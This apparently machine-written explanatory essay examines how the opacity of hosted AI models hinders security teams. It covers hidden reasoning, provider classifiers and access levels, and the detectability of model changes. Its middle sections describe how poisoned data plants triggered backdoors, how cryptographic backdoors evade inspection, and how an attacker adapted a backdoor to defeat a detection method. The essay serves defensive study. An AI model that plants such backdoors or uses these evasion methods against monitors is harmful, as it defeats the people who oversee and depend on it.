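# Opacity of hosted AI models as an obstacle to security monitoring and attribution

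## Hosted models and who can see what

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on the servers of its provider or a cloud company. Users send it text, images or files over a network and get an answer back, but they never hold its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most users of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models reach them this way. Some models are instead open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Few organisations run large models themselves because most lack the specialised chips, data and engineering capacity to do so (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, *From Models to Services*, 2026).

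When a model is hosted, its provider holds most of the facts about it and about what people do with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the way developers build, evaluate and safeguard the most capable systems as largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers. This opacity also seems to be a problem for security teams, who watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. An attack seems harder to foresee, notice and trace when it involves a model that nobody outside the provider can inspect. How far this is true depends on which facts are missing and who has them.

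### The path of one request

When a user writes to a software company's AI support assistant about an error message, the company's application first assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's ticket, and perhaps some pages from its manuals. The company is the model provider's customer, which laws often call a "deployer". Zhou and colleagues divide a hosted service into five layers, in which the customer assembles the prompt and the provider operates the interface, the serving engine and the model. They also note that the model receives instructions, user text and retrieved documents as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and that nothing in current models enforces the distinction between instructions and data. This allows prompt injection, an attack in which text planted in material the model reads makes it follow the attacker's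 instructions.

The prompt then travels to the provider's API, the interface through which programs call the model. A gateway checks the caller's key, enforces usage limits and counts tokens for billing. The key identifies the software company but not the person who wrote the ticket, though the company can attach a marker to identify that person. OpenAI suggests but does not require a "safety identifier", a hashed (scrambled) username or email address that lets it trace activity to one end user.

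Providers also use classifiers, programs that sort traffic by risk. Anthropic runs them on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and on everything the model reads, including files, memory and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger one. Anthropic then sends some risky requests to a less capable model and blocks others. A program whose API request is blocked gets an ordinary response with a refusal marker and the name of the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. OpenAI sometimes holds an answer back for further checks and shows the user no text if the answer fails them. For models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity risk, suspicious traffic can trigger an error code, and enough of it can lead OpenAI to suspend access temporarily for one user or the whole organisation, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. In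 all these cases the customer learns the outcome but not the score or threshold behind it.

If the request passes, the model usually reasons before it answers, producing a chain of thought that the customer cannot read. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw version. The customer can request a summary, written by a different model, but most of the newer Claude models return an empty field by default. Each response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer sends back unchanged on the next turn for Anthropic's server to decrypt. The customer therefore handles, and may well store, a record it cannot read. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning and offers an optional summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* reports that the hidden reasoning can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per request,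 and that the customer sees the exact count and pays for every token. Providers can withhold the reasoning because they host the models. Whoever runs gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, receives the raw chain of thought and has to decide what to do with it, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

Suppose the model now calls two tools, one to search the web for the error message and one to run a command on the company's test machine. Anthropic's servers run the search, and the customer receives the call and its result without having to execute anything, according to Anthropic's *Server tools*. The command is a client tool, so the model returns it as text, and the customer's code runs it and sends back the output. Anthropic's *Tool reference* also lists the tools for text editing, memory, and computer and browser use as client tools. If the model calls for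 a search and a command together, the search doesn't run until the customer has returned the command's output. The search result then arrives in a later response, linked to the original call only by an identifier, so a customer that wants a complete record has to match them itself. Search traffic reaches a website from the provider's servers, while any traffic from the command comes from the customer's machine.

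A support assistant may repeat this loop once or twice, but an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps with little human direction, may repeat it hundreds of times before anyone looks at the result.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. These logs can hold prompts, responses and the classifiers' outputs, although customers that OpenAI approves for zero data retention can keep their content out of them. The audit logs that OpenAI offers to API customers cover administrative events, such as new users and changed keys, but not prompts or responses, so customers who want a record of those have to keep their own.

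### What each party sees

Many customers reach a model through a cloud reseller instead of dealing with its provider. One such reseller is AWS, Amazon's cloud business, whose Bedrock service runs other companies' models in accounts that AWS operates. According to AWS, the standard arrangement gives the model's provider no access to those accounts, so the provider cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and outputs. For certain models, however, AWS requires a setting that allows it to retain customers' data and share it with the provider. Which company holds the records of a model's use can therefore depend on how the customer reached the model. Other resellers only relay traffic to a provider's API, so they see prompts and outputs but do not hold the model's weights.

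An attacked third party is outside all of this. It is any organisation hit by an attack that involves the model, as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, was in July 2026. The following comparison of what each party can see is approximate and assumes that the reseller hosts the model itself.

| | Provider | Cloud reseller | Customer | Attacked third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
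| Weights | Yes | Hosts a copy | No | No |
| Training data | Yes | Only what the provider publishes or shares | Only what the provider publishes | Only what the provider publishes |
| Update history | Yes | The versions it receives | Announced changes | Announced changes |
| System prompt | Yes, within requests it serves | Yes, within requests it serves | Yes, it writes its own | No |
| Classifiers | Design, thresholds and scores | Those it runs itself | Effects only: an error, a refusal, a fallback | No |
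| Raw chain of thought | Yes, for requests it serves | Arises on its machines | A summary or nothing, and an encrypted copy | No |
| Request logs | For a limited time, on direct requests; through a reseller only by arrangement | Depends on the retention setting | Whatever it records itself | Only records of its own systems |
| Server-side tool calls | Call, execution and result | The same, for tools it runs | Call and result | Only traffic that reaches its systems |
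| Account identity | Account and billing data of direct customers | The same for its own customers | Its own users | No |

A "yes" here means that the party has the information on its machines, though its staff may not be allowed to read it. For some customers, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs and bars its staff from reading them unless the law requires it.

The customer also knows less for certain than the customer's column suggests. Zhou and colleagues describe a boundary across which the customer sends data to the provider and gets back claims that a certain model ran and used a certain number of tokens. The "announced changes" in the column are also claims by the provider.

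### Kinds of access

Researchers who test models from outside have their own terms for these differences. Most of this discussion relies on the definitions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

Black-box access is the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse the outputs. Customers of hosted models have little beyond this. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, its activations (the internal values it computes while processing an input), its gradients (which show how small changes to the weights or the input would alter the output), and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further and see what changes). Many levels of access fall between these two. For example, an API that returns the probability of each token along with the text reveals a little about the model's internal workings.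 Casper and colleagues single out "de facto" white-box access, which lets an outsider run any procedure on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters.

Outside-the-box access is access to information about a model beyond the model itself, such as its training data, source code, documentation, deployment details, and the findings of the developer's own tests. It is independent of the other kinds of access. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model, for example, has all the weights but may not know what data it was trained on.

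Casper and colleagues drew up the scheme for auditors who want to judge a model, and they use it to argue for fuller access in audits. An investigator who wants to know what one account did on one night needs deployment records, which fall under outside-the-box access. A complete copy of the weights would not help, because the weights are the same whoever uses them. A customer with black-box access cannot see other customers' records.

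### Why information is missing

"Opacity" covers at least four situations that look alike from outside.

The provider may have the information but withhold it. For example, Anthropic has the raw chain of thought, but the customer gets a summary or an empty field. Access to the text solves this problem completely, provided the text still exists.

Even full access to records doesn't help an investigation if nobody recorded the relevant data. On Bedrock, AWS leaves it to customers to switch on logging of model inputs and outputs, and a customer that never did so has no such log to consult after an attack. Customers can also deliberately limit what AWS keeps. AWS's *Data retention* describes settings that control whether Bedrock stores their prompts and outputs, and in the strictest mode AWS writes none of that data to durable storage. Customers have good reasons to choose such settings, especially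 confidentiality, so missing records don't necessarily mean that the provider is hiding something.

A provider can also hold a record that nobody has examined. Automated checks might fail to flag an attacker's prompts, which would then stay in encrypted logs that OpenAI's staff are not allowed to read. Access to those logs helps only if it is given to someone who has a reason to look and knows what to look for. A victim who knows when an intrusion happened might find within an hour prompts that the provider had no reason to search for.

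In the last situation, all the information is available but nobody understands it. Engineers write ordinary software line by line and can read it back, but a model's weights come from training, and no known method turns them into a list of what the model will do. A provider could hold every weight of a model with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and ship it unaware. Testing does not solve this problem either because, as Casper and colleagues point out, the number of possible inputs is far too large for anyone to understand a system fully from its inputs and outputs. White-box access allows stronger tests and some study of the internal mechanisms, but it does not remove the problem, and the provider is in much the same position as an outsider with the same access.

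Information that a provider withholds from outsiders may later be deleted. If a provider keeps prompts for 30 days, it still has a prompt that it withholds from an outsider on day 20. By day 40, it will have deleted the prompt unless it had a reason to keep it.

### Anticipating, detecting and attributing

Security teams do three things for which they might want this information, and the three draw on different rows of the table.

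Anticipating an attack means working out what an attacker could do with a model, and how an attacker could turn a model the organisation uses against it. The organisation needs to know the model's capabilities and weaknesses, its training data, the results of the provider's own tests and the strength of its classifiers. White-box and outside-the-box access are the most relevant to this task. The organisation also needs the update history, because its knowledge of the model goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it or the behaviour of its users changes.

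Detection means noticing an attack while it is under way, or soon enough afterwards to limit the damage. It helps to have a current record of requests, tool calls and account activity, some idea of normal activity, and indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a network address or a file hash, that others can use to recognise the same attack. Speed matters more than completeness. The information is divided among the parties. The customer can monitor its own application, the provider can compare many accounts on its own service, and the victim sees only what reaches its own systems.

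Attribution means establishing which model, account, operator or sponsor was behind an action, and each of the four needs its own evidence. A request log that records the model version can establish which model ran. To identify the account, an investigator has to match the provider's timestamps and tool calls against the victim's records. The account may still not identify the operator, because the key may be stolen or the account may belong to a blameless software company with thousands of users, one of whom did the harm. In the second case, the investigator needs the company's records and any identifier it chose to send to the provider. The sponsor, the state or criminal group on whose behalf the operator acted, may leave no trace in the provider's records, so investigators have to look for evidence in payments, in servers that earlier attacks also used, and through ordinary intelligence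 work.

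## Anticipating attacks without access to weights or training

A security team that wants to anticipate attacks that target or use a hosted model usually has only black-box access to it. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their argument applies at least as strongly to a customer's security team, which probably has less time than an auditor.

1. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss failures that lie outside ordinary test sets, including backdoors.
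2. Testers who see only outputs cannot study the parts of a system separately. They can't tell, for example, whether the model refused a request or a filter in front of it did.
3. Results depend on the inputs that the testers happened to choose, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.
4. Explanations based on outputs are unreliable. A model's account of its own decision tends not to match the process that produced the decision.
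5. Someone with the weights can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, look inside the model for signs of a capability, and fine-tune it to see whether abilities that its developer trained out come back.
6. Someone with the training data and the developer's own test results can trace a problem to its source and aim new tests at the gaps.

Casper and colleagues add that queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of queries can rule out failures without further assumptions about the system.

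Some of these premises matter less to a security team than to an auditor. A team that cannot separate the model from its filter doesn't know what would happen if the filter failed. But an attacker who uses the same API also faces the model and filter together, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that answers from a live system are faithful to how it would behave in practice. Testing the whole service is therefore appropriate for a customer worried about misuse of the current service, though the result may not hold after the provider changes the filter.

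The concern about developers who know the tests remains more plausible. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how a provider could recognise well-known test prompts and send them to the advertised model, while sending other prompts to a cheaper one. They treat this as a scenario that a verification method should withstand. A customer can make its tests harder to recognise by writing private ones that resemble its own traffic.

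The argument depends mostly on the claims about untried inputs and about what the weights reveal. Backdoors are a hard test of both claims because an attacker deliberately hides the failure from ordinary tests.

### Poisoned training data

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Data poisoning means planting material in that text to change what a model learns. To create a backdoor, an attacker plants examples in which a trigger, such as an odd phrase, comes just before the behaviour the attacker wants. The model learns the pairing without the attacker ever needing access to the provider's systems. Attackers can also poison fine-tuning data, which developers often get from outside contractors, or upload a model that already contains a backdoor to a public repository.

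Researchers used to describe poisoning as a share of the training data, typically around 0.1%. If attacks required that share, large models would be fairly safe, because 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than an attacker could plausibly plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models got proportionally more data, about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on about 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained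 model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The team measured this using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

The poisoning attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Poisoning 0.1% of that data would have taken 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant text while the number of documents needed stays about the same.

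They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger followed. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the model's scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. The team got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the public fine-tuning API. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model on contaminated data has therefore created its own backdoor and cannot inspect the resulting weights for it.

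It is less clear how far the pretraining result extends. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made an agent misbehave only in certain circumstances might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The largest model they trained is also much smaller than the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The study gives good reason to think that planting a backdoor takes little effort, but it provides no evidence that any particular hosted model contains one.

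Casper and colleagues expect access to the training data to help investigators look for poisoning, and it surely would. But in the 13-billion-parameter case, the investigator would be looking for roughly one document in 600,000, if the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones. Searching for the trigger itself may not work, because Souly and colleagues cite a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model a response to a prompt that never appears in the training text.

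### How many tests would be enough

Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every million prompts of the kind a security team uses for testing, and the team runs 10,000 tests. If p is the chance that a single test contains the trigger, all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. For a 95% chance, the team would need about three million tests.

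In practice the team doesn't know p, so it has to reason in the other direction. Suppose that 10,000 tests turned up no failures. The highest failure rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here it means the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. This upper bound is 300 times the rate in the example, so the backdoor could easily be there.

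The rule works well for accidental failures. If a model occasionally garbles a date, and customers write the same sort of prompts as the testers did, customers will see garbled dates at about the rate the tests suggest. The rule fails when an attacker picks the inputs, because the bound describes an average over prompts like those in the test set. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt and raise the failure rate to close to 100%, regardless of the rate for other users. More tests without failures lower the bound for ordinary users but don't reduce the attacker's success rate.

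Testing random strings does not solve the problem. Modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10^22 different five-token strings. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

Real backdoors often don't require the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several models and found that fragments of it often worked. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini responded less to fragments, and the researchers warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. The billion years is therefore a worst case, but a careful attacker could get closer to it.

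### Backdoors that the weights don't reveal

A team with the weights could try to find a backdoor by examining the model itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is sometimes infeasible. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. They prove that a dishonest trainer could still keep the power to reverse any decision by slightly altering the application, without the bank being able to find out. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in any reasonable time.

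Their first construction works on any classifier, and a user who can only query the model can't detect it. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature check to the model, which treats part of each input as a possible signature. The check almost always fails, and the model gives the original classifier's answer. If the check passes, the model gives the answer the trainer chose. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature, so no feasible number of queries will find one. Someone with the weights might notice the check, which this construction does not try to hide, but still couldn't find an input that passes it.

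The second construction hides the backdoor from someone who has the weights as well. It applies to a much simpler kind of model, which decides yes or no by the sign of a sum:

h(x) = sgn( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here x is the input, the vectors gᵢ and offsets bᵢ are random, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of gᵢ and x, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. An honest trainer draws the gᵢ from a normal distribution, while a dishonest one uses a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to the input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and the decision flips. To tell the tampered vectors from normally distributed ones, an auditor would have to solve problems thought hard enough to base post-quantum cryptography on. The trainer can use exactly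 the agreed algorithm and data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a neural network with one hidden layer.

For models like these, an auditor with the weights and the training data could do essentially no better than guess whether a backdoor exists, whatever efficient test they ran. Access to the weights therefore cannot guarantee that a model has no backdoor. Casper and colleagues hope that thoroughly understanding a model's internals could provide evidence that a failure is absent, but this result limits how far that is possible.

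Access to weights is still useful. The white-box proof covers small networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the repeated updates used to train larger ones. The attack also requires a dishonest trainer. The researchers think backdoors made by poisoning the data would probably leave detectable traces, which suggests that a stranger who plants documents on the web is easier to catch than a corrupt provider or an insider on its training team. Anyone who sees a single doctored input next to the original can also work out the white-box backdoor's secret vector by subtraction.

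Goldwasser and colleagues also consider defences that don't require anyone to find the backdoor. The trainer could prove that it carried out the training correctly, including the choice of random numbers, though the provider of a hosted model would have to agree to this. A defender could also add noise to each input and average the answers, so that small alterations lose their effect, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how large the alterations are. A little extra training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that it computes the same answers and further training of the usual kind doesn't change it.

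### Scanning for ordinary backdoors

Backdoors from poisoned data are usually less well hidden. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and has it continue in 510 different ways. In a poisoned model, many of the continuations contain pieces of the poisoned examples. The scanner collects strings that keep recurring and measures three effects of each on the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable, to make it differ from what the model would otherwise have written, and to leave a distinctive pattern in the attention weights, which record how strongly the model links each token to the others.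 Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts to see whether any changes the model's behaviour.

The method detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (the 95% upper bound from the exact version of the rule of three). A rate that high would be a nuisance in a repository with thousands of models.

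Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-sentence backdoors. BAIT uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, and ICLScan uses only prompts and outputs.

| Poisoned model | Number | ICLScan (prompts and outputs) | BAIT (token probabilities) | Microsoft scanner (model files) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 67% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |
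| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0% | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 33% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 42% | 77% | 83% |

The black-box method, ICLScan, found 13 of the 36 models and the scanner found 31, even though ICLScan had to be given the exact sentence it was looking for. Casper and colleagues would predict this result. However, the scanner's developers ran the comparison on models they had poisoned themselves, and ICLScan and BAIT both did worse than in their original papers. Customers of a hosted model may also be unable to use BAIT, which needs token probabilities. Anthropic's API returned none, according to a March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues.

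A larger test is less favourable to white-box methods. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to fear, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy for comparison. Gradient-based search, in which Casper and colleagues placed much of their confidence, never recovered a planted trigger. It instead found ordinary jailbreaks, which made the models misbehave but were unrelated to the backdoor.

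Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much cruder method. They inserted each of about 24,000 candidate strings into about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. The method needs only prompts and outputs, so a customer could in principle run it on a hosted model with about 3.6 million requests, if the provider's classifiers didn't block them. But the researchers had put the real trigger among the candidates, and a defender would have to think of it before the method could find it.

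*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a method for detecting backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model. The method tries a battery of likely triggers. When an attacker had used a reference to an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards, a reference to any other RFC also exposed the backdoor. Detecting a different kind of trigger would have required different probes.

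*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by fragments scattered through a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model, rather than by a string. Such triggers may also defeat the Microsoft scanner, which its developers say they designed mainly for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free continuations was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This casts doubt on the idea for this kind of trigger but does not settle the matter, because the test used short continuations at a single setting, while the scanner sweeps 510 settings.

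Attempts to find a backdoor's trigger from the model's internals have had mixed results. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad behaviour and looked for a trigger defined by its meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A trigger is much easier to notice when it is in the prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, describes internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, although the researchers already knew the triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, which detected imminent misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99% (50% is chance and 100% is perfect). Some worked even though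 their training examples contained no hint of the trigger. Monitoring a model's activations while it runs may therefore be more promising than searching for triggers in advance, but only the company that runs a hosted model can monitor its activations.

All of these results depend on the attacker not knowing about the defence. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a way to read part of a backdoor's trigger from the weights of a fine-tuned model without running it. The method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. When Khilar adapted the attack to evade the method, it worked on none of 16 backdoors, and the backdoors were as effective as before.

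### The comparison with closed software

Security teams might reply that this problem is not new, because they have long defended operating systems, databases and phones whose source code they have never seen. Rather than try to predict every flaw, they install updates, restrict what each program can reach and watch for odd behaviour. Casper and colleagues criticise black-box auditing by comparing it to judging software without reading or modifying its source code, but most organisations buy software that way.

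Comparing hosted models to closed-source software leaves out how much a team can do with a program without its source code. A company that installs a closed program has a copy of the binary, the machine code that the computer runs. It can record a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and it can pin the version, staying on it until the next one has passed the company's tests. Analysts can run the binary on an isolated machine, step through its instructions, and compare two versions to see what an update changed. Outside researchers regularly find flaws in closed-source products this way.

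Customers of a hosted model can do none of these things, and they often cannot confirm from text outputs alone which model answered. Zhou and colleagues reviewed cryptographic and hardware protections against a dishonest provider and found none that customers could adopt without the provider's cooperation.

This is a good reply, but part of it applies to any hosted service. Many companies use hosted email and payroll systems that they can't copy or take apart either, and they manage the risk by limiting the data and permissions they hand over. The other part is specific to models and remains even when a company downloads an open-weight one. The company can then copy and pin the model, but its analysts have no equivalent of a disassembler, the tool that turns a binary into instructions a person can follow. The scanners find some backdoors, but work by Goldwasser and colleagues suggests that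 for some models no efficient tool could find them all.

The defences that carry over best to hosted models don't depend on predicting the attack. A company that can't rule out a backdoor in its support assistant can still keep the assistant away from the customer database and require a person to approve any command on a live system. The company will find it harder to decide which risks to deal with first. When a flaw turns up in ordinary software, the maker can usually list the affected versions, and the security team can check whether it runs one of them. With a backdoor in a hosted model, the team may have only its own test results to check, and the attacker's trigger would not have affected those.

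## Unannounced changes and how to verify which model ran

A customer's test results describe a hosted model as it was on the day of the test. The results still apply a month later only if the service has not changed, and the customer usually has to rely on the provider to say whether it has.

Zhou and colleagues define what it would mean for a provider to deliver the promised model. If M* is the model the customer contracted for and S is the service that actually answers, then for every input x in the customer's workload

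D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε.

Here S(x) and M*(x) are the probability distributions over complete answers, including any hidden reasoning. D is an agreed measure of the distance between two distributions, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. (A further condition requires the bill to match the tokens used.) The definition compares distributions because a model's output is partly random. An unchanged model can give two different answers to the same prompt, so a customer can't detect a breach from individual answers.

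### What can change

In the simplest case, the provider trains a better version of a model and serves the new weights under the existing name. A security team's earlier test results then describe a different model from the one it is now using.

A provider can also leave the weights alone and change other parts of the service, such as the system prompt in its own chat product or the classifiers that screen requests. After such a change, a jailbreak that a classifier used to stop may get through, or the service may start refusing an analyst's legitimate request to explain a piece of malware.

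With routing, the service picks one of several models for each request. Anthropic, for example, sends some risky requests to a less capable model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) object in *OPEN-1B* that AI companies can downgrade the service that subscribers pay for, and cite an Anthropic help page on why Claude switched models during a conversation. Routing makes a security team's work harder because a harmless test prompt and a real attack may reach different models.

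Providers also compress models through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. This saves memory and often makes the model faster, and the loss of accuracy can be hard to notice. When Cai and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with an 8-bit version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the average score fell from 78.17% to 77.84%. They warn that compression might still have unintended effects on a model's safety.

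Faults in the serving software can degrade answers without anyone deciding to change anything. A provider can also deliberately substitute a cheaper model for the one it bills for, such as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for the 405-billion-parameter version, perhaps only to relieve a busy server. A reseller that relays traffic could do the same without the original provider knowing.

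| Change | Earlier tests | Detection rules | Replaying an incident | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, old name | Describe a different model | Baselines of normal behaviour go out of date | Possible only if the provider kept the old weights | Yes, until the provider retires the version |
| New system prompt or classifiers | Describe the weights but not the service | Refusals and errors may jump | Requires the old settings too | Usually not |
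| Routing | Cover only the models that the test prompts reached | Normal behaviour becomes a mixture | Requires a record of the route | Only if the provider agrees not to reroute |
| Compression | Mostly hold, but rare failures may differ | Small shifts that are hard to notice | Answers may differ slightly | Only if the version fixes the precision |
| Infrastructure fault | Hold except for affected requests | Odd output may look like an attack | May fail because the fault comes and goes | No |
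| Deliberate substitution | May describe a model that ordinary requests don't reach | Baselines may describe the substitute | Misleading if the provider replays the advertised model | No |

Pinning a hosted model means requesting a dated version instead of a general name that the provider can point to newer weights. It is worth doing because it gives the customer time to test a new version before switching. But the customer has no copy of the weights, so it can't hash them to check whether the pinned version has changed.

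Pinning also doesn't make an exact replay possible. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and ran the same open-weight models on their own machines. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so in theory the answers should have been identical. They never got an exact match, probably because of differences in how GPUs and serving software do the arithmetic. In a session with hundreds of steps, one different word early on could lead the agent to act very differently later, so an investigator who replays the session and sees a different action hasn't shown that the model changed.

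### ChatGPT in 2023

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. One test asked whether a number was prime. GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March but only 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* presented this as a complete reversal.

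Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "composite", without doing any arithmetic. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published on AI Snake Oil, they called all four versions equally awful at the task. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they saw no evidence of lost capability, but that the models' behaviour had changed.

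Chen and colleagues also report results for primes and composites together, which are harder to explain by guessing. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 24.4% in March but lowered it by 0.1% in June. For GPT-3.5, the same request lowered accuracy by 0.9% in March and raised it by 15.8% in June. They also report that GPT-4 in March and GPT-3.5 in June got most numbers of both kinds right. The two teams disagree about whether GPT-4 became worse at the task, but they agree that the same prompt produced different behaviour three months later.

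A change in a hosted model's behaviour can cause trouble for a security team even if the model is no less able than before. Suppose a team uses the model to sort alerts into malicious and harmless, and its default guess on hard cases flips from "malicious" to "harmless". The team will start to miss attacks. If the default flips the other way and the team tests only on known attacks, the model's scores will improve while analysts get many more false alarms. The team needs to test on both malicious and harmless alerts, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues needed composite numbers.

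### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and early September of that year. On 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many more, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

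On 25 August a configuration error on some servers began assigning high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Around the same time, a change to the way Claude picks its next token exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug caused a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens to sometimes return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the chip processes together). It could appear or disappear depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on.

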